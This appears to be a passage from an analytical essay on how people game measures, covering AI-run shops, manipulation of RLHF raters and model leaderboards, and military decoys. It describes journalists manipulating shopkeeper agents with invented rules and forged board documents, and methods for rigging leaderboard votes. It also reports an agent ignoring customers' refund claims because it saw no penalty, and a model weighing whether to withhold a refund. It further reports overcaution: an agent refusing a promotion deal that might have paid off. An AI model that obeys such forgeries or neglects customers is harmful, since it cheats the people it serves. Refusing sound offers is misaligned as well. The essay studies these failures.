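Most of these losses were only potential. The agent estimated that the orders it took during the promotion would have cost about $493,000 to fill, against revenue of $40. One order was for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether it could afford the orders, the agent sought advice from Andon Labs and cancelled them. In another case, people posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to resell laptops for $5 each, but a person had to approve every purchase and nobody placed the order. Andon Labs also found that when well-meaning customers or its own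 staff reminded an agent of its profit goal, this helped to offset the stream of exploitative requests.

### The newsroom test

In November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* run a copy of the shop in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes the three-week test in an article that the Greek newspaper *To Vima* also published.

The first version of the agent used the older Sonnet 3.7. It kept strictly to its rules when only a handful of people were in the chat, but began to give in to users after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it declared that everything would be free for a day. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it had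 lost more than $1,000.

The second version, which had a newer model and the supervising agent, refused to lower prices for a while. Then a reporter produced forged documents saying that the company's board had suspended the supervisor's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on to the supervisor, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again. A second agent adds little protection if it accepts the same false evidence as the first.

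This test is more independent than Anthropic's own, but it probably overstates what an ordinary shop would face. Anthropic had invited the journalists to find weaknesses, and reporters gain more from a good story than from free snacks. Few customers would send 140 messages to get a can of cola, though more might for a games console. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its instructions as the record of conversations grew. If so, persistent users have an advantage that tests with short conversations will not reveal.

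### What changed in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs tested another agent on journalists. About 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* could ask it to buy things for people attending a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). They immediately tried to break it. The agent refused requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects. It also refused a request that one editor tried to make look official by forging a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff.

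The result is encouraging because forged documents had fooled both agents in the *Wall Street Journal* test a few months earlier, but it involved only one letter. A refusal to buy prohibited goods also doesn't show that an agent will refuse an unwise discount. Petersson treated the refusal as a test of whether people could get illegal goods from an AI, and the 2025 shopkeeper had turned down orders for sensitive items while giving away its stock. The *Fortune* agent also lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases that it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference.

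Petersson told *Fortune* that the original vending machine did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better now. He has a commercial interest in saying so. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs began offering an agent called Pion to run other people's companies. Anthropic has a similar interest, because it sells the models it tested in its own shop. Both companies' accounts of failure are more convincing than their accounts of success, because neither gains much by inventing embarrassing losses.

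Andon Labs has also opened shops to the public. At Andon Market in San Francisco, which an agent based on Claude manages, a customer tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out the shop's profit margins, but failed at both, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Yet by September the shop had only $60,000 left of its original $100,000. Slashdot quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the shop sold little that anyone needed.

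PBS's *The barista is human* describes a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026 with Google's Gemini in charge of hiring, stock and most other decisions, while human baristas made the coffee. Petersson (2026), in a talk called *Vending-Bench*, recalls that Gemini also accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate.

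The new model, GPT-5.5, may be too strict. It refused when an influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers offered to promote the café in return for something free. Petersson thought the deal might have been worth making, although nobody knows whether it would have been. Counting only the discounts an agent refuses would reward it for turning down good offers as well as bad ones, much as a benchmark that scores tutors on withholding answers can reward them for being unhelpful.

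The café's accounts are not enough to tell which model did better, because Gemini was in charge while newspapers were covering the opening and GPT-5.5 took over after that attention had faded. The total was still a loss after the change. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

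Profit is therefore a poor measure of how easily customers can exploit these agents. A shop with few visitors loses money even if its agent firmly refuses discounts, and a busy shop can make money even if its agent gives away far too much.

The café's agent also misread its own sales records. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, GPT-5.5 concluded that they were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time. Similarly, the school kept its pass mark at 67 because its results couldn't show how students would respond to a higher one. Records of successful bargaining also don't show what customers would have paid if the agent had refused.

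### Automated refunds

Refunds are hard to automate because a shop often can't tell whether a customer's complaint is true. Suppose a shop sells goods for $10 each, 5 customers in every 100 receive something broken, and inspecting a claim costs $8. Refunding everyone who asks costs $50 per 100 orders. Inspecting every claim first adds $40, so automatic refunds look clearly better on past data.

Once customers notice that nobody checks, some will make false claims. If there are f false claims per 100 orders, automatic refunds cost

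10 × (5 + f) dollars.

If inspection deters people from lying, it still costs $90, so automatic refunds cost more when f is greater than 4. The number of complaints that end with a satisfied customer would not reveal this extra cost, because each successful false claim raises that number.

Refunds grew quickly at Anthropic's shop, but the company's report doesn't separate false claims from genuine ones. Andon Labs has since added refund demands, dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries to its simulation. According to Epoch AI, the agent's score in this version is its bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

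A simulation that scores only money has the opposite weakness. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one competition between agents, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. TechRepublic treats GPT-5.6 Sol as the winner, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182.

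An agent that ignores every claim avoids paying false ones, but it also cheats customers whose goods were broken. In a real shop, those customers could complain publicly, dispute the payment with their bank or shop elsewhere. Petersson also describes a simulation in which another model considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real and so couldn't be harmed. Results like these are weak evidence of how an agent would treat real customers, honest or not.

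### Drivers and attention reminders

The shops show groups finding and sharing weaknesses, but not how each person's behaviour changes with practice. A study of drivers gives some evidence on that. Cars with partial automation can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver still has to watch the road. Some of these cars measure attention by steering wheel movement and issue a reminder when it stops. A slight turn of the wheel ends the reminder, even if the driver has not looked up.

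In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published a study of fourteen people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, switched on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds, and as they gained experience, fewer reminders escalated to a more urgent stage.

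These results alone could mean that the reminders worked as intended, and that drivers learned what the car required and began to comply sooner. About half of the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who responded by turning the wheel slightly was correcting the car's mistake rather than gaming the system.

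But the institute also found that, over the weeks, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel during a reminder and in the seconds before and after it. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder ended. This fits the view that they had learned how little the system required of them, and is hard to explain if they had only learned to comply.

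The study was small and had no comparison group driving without reminders. Drivers might have paid less attention over the month anyway because they had come to trust the car. Counting answered reminders can't distinguish between these explanations, because a driver who looks up and turns the wheel leaves the same record as one who turns it while reading a message.

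## When the measure is learned from users' ratings and choices

A designer who doubts measures written in advance can have the system learn its goal from its users, by asking which results they prefer or watching what they choose. Russell's criticism of fixed objectives supports this approach. But learning from users also gives them a new reason to adapt, because their answers and choices now determine what the system does.

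### How comparisons train a reward model

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Software then fits a reward model, which gives each response a number, r, chosen so that the numbers explain the raters' choices as well as possible. It usually assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

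The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn raters' choices between responses into rewards. If raters pick response A over response B 73% of the time, for example, A's reward is one point higher than B's. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, so the reward model serves as a performance measure even though nobody wrote it down in advance.

A rater who understands this can gain by misreporting. Suppose she mildly prefers short answers and would honestly pick the shorter one 60% of the time, while most other raters like long answers. If she picks the shorter one every time, she pulls the reward model further towards her own taste, and her choices look like those of someone who strongly dislikes long answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, concludes that a platform collecting such data has to design incentives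 as well as questions. Many paid raters probably don't care enough about the result to misreport, but users who rate their own assistant might.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three users share an assistant that has to answer them all in the same style. On a scale where higher numbers mean more detail, they want 2, 4 and 9. If the system averages their reports, honest users get a style of 5. The third user can do better by reporting 21, because

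(2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9.

She gets exactly what she wants, and the other two get far more detail than they like.

Limiting reports to between 0 and 10 makes her lie less effective, but the others can lie too. The first user reports 0, the third reports 10, and the second reports 2 to bring the average to 4, her favourite. None of them can gain by changing their report. The resulting style is reasonable, but all three reports are false, so a developer who believed them would misjudge every user.

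If the system takes the median (the middle report), honest users get a style of 4 and nobody gains by lying. The third user can report 21 and the median is still 4. If she reports less than 4, the median falls and she is worse off. Likewise, the first user wants a style below 4 but can only leave the median unchanged or raise it, and the second user already has what she wants.

However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people care. Suppose each step away from their favourite style lowers satisfaction by 1 point for the first two users and by 5 for the third, perhaps because she needs the detail for her work. The median is still 4, which lowers their total satisfaction by 2 + 0 + 25 = 27 points, while a style of 9 would lower it by only 7 + 5 + 0 = 12. Asking users how much they care wouldn't solve this, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate it.

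The median also stops working if people's preferences have a different shape. If the third user wants either full detail or a one-line answer, she may prefer 2 to 4. She can then move the median from 4 to 2 by reporting 0.

### What a guarantee of honest feedback costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a method can also serve raters well when they disagree. In their model, the system tries to maximize its raters' average satisfaction. They proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains great influence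 by claiming to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

Preventing this can greatly reduce average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit. The proof uses a theorem from the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule must either always obey one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both of the two options may be bad.

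A designer can avoid this limit by assuming more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response and takes the median for each feature. It allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the system that does best in the worst plausible case. They assume the system can adjust every feature independently of the others, which seems doubtful for features such as length and detail.

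Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can leave raters a small incentive to lie. The most a rater can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The loss in average satisfaction is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The first part comes from using a median in place of an average, and the second from estimation errors. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first part, but each rater then has to make 64 times as many comparisons to halve the second as well. These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller.

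Payment is another way to encourage honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) presents a scheme in which truthful workers earn more influence or money over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Assistance games

Strategic behaviour can also make a system better. In an assistance game, the two players, a person and a machine, get the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, and the machine learns about it from her actions. She knows this, so she may choose an action because of what it will teach the machine.

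Suppose a user picks a film tonight, and a recommender system then picks her next ten. She would enjoy tonight's comedy slightly more than a documentary (6 points versus 5), but she generally enjoys documentaries much more (5 points each, versus 2 for comedies). If she picks the comedy, as nearly everyone does, the system learns little about her taste and recommends more comedies, because most people like them. If she picks the documentary, it recommends documentaries.

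| Her choice tonight | Tonight | Next ten films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Documentary | 5 | 50 | 55 |

She gives up one point tonight and gains 30 later. This is strategic adaptation, but it serves the designer's goal. A machine that took her choice only as a sign of what she felt like watching would be slightly wrong about tonight's films, but it would still learn her general taste.

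That argument holds only if the machine serves one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people and tries to maximise their combined payoff. Each person still cares about their own payoff, so they may gain by giving a misleading demonstration. The same voting theorem applies when people care much less about the demonstrations themselves than about what the machine does afterwards.

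Fickinger and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated people on a five-by-six grid, where squares differed in three features that each person might value. Each person demonstrated one route, and the machine inferred a single set of values from both routes and then chose its own route. When the first person valued something the second also liked, the second did best by demonstrating her favourite route. When the first person valued only a feature the second did not care about, the second did better by demonstrating a misleading route. The researchers' software calculated these responses, so the experiment shows that a person can benefit from misleading the machine, but not that real people would work out how.

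People have less reason to mislead a system that learns from their choices when doing so means choosing things they don't like. Suppose three housemates each watch films alone for a while, and a machine then picks one film for them to watch together, based on the kind each person chose most often. A housemate loses 1 point each evening she watches anything but her favourite kind, and the shared film is worth at most 5 points to her. To hide her favourite, she has to choose something else on at least half the evenings. If the housemates watch alone for more than ten evenings, she loses more than 5 points this way, so she does better by watching what she likes.

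A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang, 2020), proved more generally that people do best by being honest if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. But if the machine were going to choose the housemates' films for the next year, a housemate could gain far more than 5 points by misleading it. Like the median, their honest choices would show which films they liked best but not how much they cared.

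### Users who shape their recommendations

People adapt to systems that learn from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people used a music player the researchers had built, with 657 kept in the analysis. Each person listened for five minutes as they normally would on a service such as Spotify, then for another five after getting new information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

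The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no such information.

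Participants who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. Expecting personal recommendations raised the number by 3.6. It also led people to skip three more songs within the first five seconds, possibly to give the algorithm more information quickly.

Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, since telling people that an algorithm tracks likes is close to asking for them. That can't easily explain why participants told only about listening time used three fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing. Promising recommendations also changed behaviour, even when participants were given no hint about which buttons mattered.

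Participants described similar habits outside the study. Some ignored songs they enjoyed because they didn't want many more like them. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked because they loved the band. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. Cen and colleagues report that about 47% clearly described such behaviour, but this figure is rough because they had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

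Most of this behavior looks more like teaching than gaming, because these users want the system to learn their tastes. It can still mislead a company that treats every like as enjoyment. If likes rise after the company changes its algorithm, users may be happier with the songs, or they may be working harder to correct the algorithm. The experiment doesn't show whether these tactics get people better music, because the player didn't respond to the tactics.

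### Votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards for language models also rely on people's comparisons, and some voters may want a wrong result. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer has a reason to rig the vote.

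*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could raise a chosen model's rank on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, because simple software could tell from the words in an answer, with over 95% accuracy, whether it came from the chosen model. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears. In simulations based on past votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, while moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381. Because the chosen model appears in only some comparisons, the attacker would have to go through about 206,000 in total to move it from fifth to first.

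Votes on other models can help too. Suppose three voters honestly rank models A, B and C in that order, two others rank them B, C, A, and each voter compares every pair.

| | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| A's three supporters vote for C over B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

An attacker can move a model from second to first in a ranking without changing any votes on that model, by rigging votes on other models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who knew which models were answering raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who rigged only the votes involving that model.

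An attacker can manipulate a leaderboard even with honest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 past votes on 55 models to simulate voters who chose their requests carefully. Adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which one model did well, moved that model from 33rd place to 18th. Each vote matched a real person's preference, so a search for false votes would find nothing. The votes were misleading only because they gave Hungarian far more weight than ordinary users would.

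Developers can also manipulate a ranking by choosing which models to enter. In simulations with Arena data from January 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that some models gained seven or more places when their developer entered one extra copy. The leaderboard credits the developer with its highest-ranked entry, so each copy is another chance to score well.

These studies show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it. All of them used simulations, and Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. Large leaderboards are also harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues could raise many models two or three places by manipulating under 2% of the votes, but found that the number of votes required grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. On LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more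 than 5 million votes, 2% would be over 100,000.

Defences also have drawbacks. Requiring people to log in makes fake accounts more expensive, but may change who votes and what they ask. A site can publish slightly wrong scores to catch attackers who match their votes to the public ranking to look normal, but everyone else sees a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that disagreed strongly with past results. Even with their strictest filter, the more effective attacks still gained at least six places, and such a filter could also discard honest votes for a model that people had underrated.

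### Users who act together

A single user usually has little influence over a system that learns from millions of people, but groups can have much more. Users can coordinate what they do, or what data they supply, to change what a system learns, which researchers call algorithmic collective action.

Suppose a delivery app learns the lowest fee each driver will accept and offers the average. All 1,000 drivers would accept $6. If one of them holds out for $8, the average rises to $6.002 and she gets no work. If they all hold out, the app learns that it has to pay $8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research on real strategies like this for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

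Music fans could use similar tactics to promote artists whom recommendation systems tend to overlook. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested a plan in which fans add a song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get up to 40 times more recommendations for a song, while recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same. Nobody has yet organised real fans to try it, and a platform that noticed the plan might change its system.

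*Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares users who coordinate with users who each try to anticipate how the system will change. A job applicant might avoid popular keywords, for example, because she expects an automated screening system to give them less weight once everyone uses them. In the paper's model, when more people think ahead like this, repeated retraining reaches a stable result sooner, but the result is the same, so nobody is better off in the long run. Coordination can help because a group, unlike an individual, can change what the system learns.

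Users gain most from coordinating when their goals partly overlap with the platform's. If the goals are identical, each user acting alone already does what is best for the group. If they are exactly opposed, what users lose by steering the model cancels what they gain. The company running the delivery app wants accurate predictions of what drivers will accept, and drivers want those predictions to be high, so the drivers can give the company accurate evidence that they require a higher fee.

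Larger groups don't always do better. In simulations of a lender that used credit data, Zhu and colleagues found that a plan designed for 30% of borrowers overshot its target when more joined. Separate groups can also interfere with each other. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) give each group a way to estimate its influence when it knows only part of what the others are doing. They have tested it only on simulated and deliberately edited data.

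### Learning from an enemy

An enemy has no reason to reveal anything truthfully, because it does better when the attacker misunderstands what it values and what it can do. If an army trained a model to infer which sites matter most to an enemy from how heavily they are guarded, the enemy could post guards around an empty warehouse. Users who shape their recommendations, by contrast, want the system to understand them, and even users who exaggerate their ratings want it to serve them.

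An attacker can still learn something from actions that an enemy could fake only by giving up something valuable. An enemy that sends scarce fuel to a tank unit has probably shown that the unit matters, much as the housemates showed their tastes by what they spent their evenings watching. But an enemy may be protecting an army, so it will sacrifice much more to keep up a lie than the housemates, who stopped lying once the sacrifice outweighed the value of a shared film.

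## How military opponents falsify the evidence of success

An army that attacks another needs to know whether the attack worked, but most of the evidence lies on ground the enemy controls. The enemy can hide its real losses, fake others, and clean up the site before anyone inspects it. Diehl and Sloan point out in *Battle Damage Assessment* that early battles were small and short enough for a commander to watch in full. Commanders who send aircraft and missiles against distant targets rely on reports from other people and sensors.

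### From a strike to a claim about the enemy

Armed forces use measures of effectiveness to judge whether their actions are having the intended effect, which a count of strikes flown does not show. In 1969, for example, American reconnaissance teams called in 1,016 air strikes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle supply route through Laos to North Vietnam's forces in the south, and killed an estimated 718 soldiers. The aim was to cut off supplies. But by one estimate in the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, those forces needed as few as 15 trucks a day, and at least 15 were almost certain to get through.

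Much of the evidence comes from battle damage assessment, the work of finding out what a strike hit and how badly. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, aircrews first reported what they had aimed at and what they thought they had hit. Analysts then looked for the damage in cockpit video, satellite pictures and other intelligence. If nobody could photograph a site for two or three days after an attack, analysts found it very hard to tell which aircraft had caused which damage.

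Analysts have to make further judgements to turn a count of hits into a claim about the enemy's strength. They have to decide whether a damaged vehicle is out of action or will be back in a week. To say what share of its tanks the enemy has lost, they have to know how many it had, which is usually an estimate too. And losing a quarter of its tanks weakens an army only if it needed them for what it was doing.

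### How decoys spoil a count

Suppose a sensor reports 80% of real tanks as tanks, and also 20% of decoys. If the enemy has 100 tanks (T) and D decoys, the share of reported tanks that are real is

0.8T / (0.8T + 0.2D).

| Decoys | Real tanks reported | Decoys reported as tanks | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 400 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 320 | 20% |

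The sensor is equally good in every row. If four in five of its reports were correct in a test against 100 decoys, the designer can't expect the same in a war, because the enemy decides how many decoys to build.

If the attacker has 80 bombs that never miss, and the crews drop each one on a different reported tank, they will report 80 tanks destroyed whether there are 100 decoys or 400. They will have destroyed 64 real tanks in the first case and only 40 in the second.

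A second sensor can help if it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. Both sensors will then report 64 of the real tanks and only 16 of the 400 decoys, which brings the share of real tanks among the reported targets back to 80%. But a well-made decoy may fool both sensors for the same reason, and then the second one adds very little.

Whether decoys are worth building depends on what they cost and what they draw. If the attacker has plenty of munitions and fires at everything the sensor reports, a decoy wastes on average

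chance of fooling the sensor × cost of a munition.

If a decoy has a one-in-five chance of drawing a $100,000 bomb, it pays for itself if it costs less than $20,000. The limit is higher if the enemy can repair and reuse the decoy.

When bombs are scarce, decoys save tanks instead. In the example with 80 bombs, 300 extra decoys save 24 tanks. If a tank is worth $2 million, the decoys save $48 million, or $160,000 per decoy, even though the attacker spends no more on bombs than before.

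Bombing decoys can make sense for attackers. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, drew on his experience as an American A-10 pilot over Kosovo to argue that when targets are rare and weapons plentiful, it is better to waste some bombs than to let real targets escape. At the prices above, a bomb is worth dropping if more than one report in 20 is real. An enemy with 100 tanks would need 7,600 decoys to push the share that low. Far fewer decoys would make the count of destroyed tanks unreliable, even while bombing remained worthwhile.

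Decoys in Ukraine have drawn Russian missiles and made Russia's count of its hits less reliable. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. A wooden copy costs a tiny fraction of what a cruise missile does. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed hits on more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Decoys may explain only part of the excess, because armies also exaggerate.

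Russia has sent cheap decoy drones alongside its attack drones to use up Ukraine's air defences. The decoys can also distort a defender's figures. If 60 of 100 incoming drones are unarmed decoys, and the defenders shoot down all 60 and 20 of the armed ones, they can report stopping 80% of the attack even though half of the armed drones got through.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, while Serbian forces were driving hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians from their homes in Kosovo. NATO aircraft attacked bridges, power stations, factories and the army in the field. To avoid anti-aircraft fire, crews mostly stayed above 10,000 feet, where Haun found it hard to tell a decoy from a real vehicle.

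Four sets of figures for the army's losses appeared over the following year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares them:

| Who gave the figure | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

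NATO's September figures came from a review of 1,955 missions in which crews had claimed hits. The reviewers accepted a claim only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or a wreck. The Independent reported that investigators checking the 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence. They attributed 19 claims to duplicate reports and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

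*Newsweek* accused the Air Force of suppressing a report that showed far smaller losses. The magazine took its figures from a draft by a team that had searched the strike sites on the ground. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), the team's deputy leader replied that the team's job had been to examine whatever equipment was left, not to count successful strikes. The 14 tanks were also only part of the 26 wrecks. The other 12 were self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

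The dispute was therefore mostly about the other 67. NATO argued that the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away, as armies normally do. The survey team started work in July, when some of the strikes were three months old, and the magazine says the Serbs had about a hundred heavy transporters. Haun's experience fits NATO's argument, since the Serbs left behind only those of his targets that he hit in the last days of the war.

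On the other hand, the team found no drag marks where vehicles were supposed to have been, and it is unclear why troops under air attack would have risked moving a ruined tank. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations also listed only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, out of more than 1,000. But the team saw 14 wrecked tanks, so the declarations can't be a full record of the losses either.

Neither side's account is neutral. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and *True Blue* is by a writer who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war. The Yugoslav general who admitted losing 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when NATO had lost two to enemy fire. The ground survey shows that the air strikes wrecked at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, but how many more they put out of action is uncertain.

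The strikes looked much more successful when measured by tanks hit than by wrecks left behind. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that the Yugoslav army had about 350 tanks in Kosovo. On that estimate, the air strikes hit roughly 27% of the tanks by NATO's count, but the wrecks left behind amounted to 7%. NATO's reviewers did not establish how badly each vehicle was damaged, so a "successful strike" might have knocked off a track that the crew could repair on the spot.

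They recorded only 25 strikes on objects they recognised as decoys, among all types of target. They would have counted any decoy that looked real in both sources as a tank or gun. In The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, a Yugoslav official told a reporter that troops fired their missiles and then put mock-ups where the batteries had been. Nobody has confirmed his account, but the trick would defeat a simple two-source rule, because evidence of a real launch from the same spot would make the mock-up look genuine.

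#### Two strikes, eleven years later

In 2010 Haun went back to Kosovo to check six of his own strikes. In one of the two he describes, on April 8, 1999, he had fired a missile at what he took to be a self-propelled gun in a small convoy. Two brothers who had fought for the Kosovo Liberation Army described the same attack and showed him the damage. They told him that the gun had burned where it stood and that Serbian or NATO troops had since towed away other vehicles hit nearby.

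On May 12 he had bombed a long metal barn. Serbian tanks had recently been seen in similar buildings, intelligence reports placed armour in the village, and muddy tracks led to the barn from earthworks like those that tanks used. The barn burned with yellowish-green smoke, as another building had after a strike on armour the day before. He believed for over a decade that he had destroyed tanks, until the farmer's family told him that the tanks had been there but had left the day before the attack. The bombs killed about 60 sheep and could easily have killed the farmer and his wife.

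The Serbs may not have meant to deceive anyone at the barn, since every clue was genuine but a day old. Haun concludes that no target is truly fixed, because a building's use can change overnight. He warns that his evidence is anecdotal, partly because unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

#### What the tank count could have shown

Even an exact tank count would have been hard to interpret. As Haun points out, an army that fears air strikes will hide its tanks, so a low count may mean the strikes are deterring it. A high count may mean the enemy is determined enough to keep using its tanks regardless of losses.

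Clark argued that NATO had succeeded in keeping the Yugoslav army in hiding and ineffective. The army did hide, but it did not need tanks to drive out unarmed civilians. Haun saw troops drive from village to village in civilian cars they had taken, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. He concludes that the strikes on the army failed because they neither stopped the expulsions nor persuaded the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to withdraw. He thinks Milošević gave in because of Russian pressure and the threat to the economy and his own power. *True Blue* gives more credit to the army's losses. Counting tanks cannot settle that disagreement because it is about Milošević's reasons.

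Other forces besides the Serbs have used these methods. Vick, Moore and colleagues observe in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (2002) that as air forces became better at finding large units in the open, their enemies began operating in smaller groups and hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and trees.

### The hunt for Scud launchers, 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. According to the Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, they were so inaccurate that the American air commander, General Charles Horner, called the Scud "a lousy weapon". The danger was political, because Arab countries might leave the coalition that the United States had assembled against Iraq if Israel struck back. Coalition aircraft, and later special forces, therefore hunted for the mobile launchers, large vehicles that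 fired a missile and then drove off to hide.

Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey of 1993, which Frontline's *weapons* page quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. The crews had usually hit something, but most of the objects, and perhaps all of them, seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors. Strike crews saw 42 launches but found the launcher well enough to attack in only eight of those cases.

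The reports could hardly all have been true, because Iraq had only 36 mobile launchers by American estimates at the start of the war. That figure was too low, according to a later Pentagon study, but UN inspectors found at least ten launchers still in Iraqi hands after the war. Time reported that commanders had publicly claimed to have destroyed only 16 mobile launchers, and that the Pentagon later conceded the damage was less than it had thought. Iraq maintained that it had lost none.

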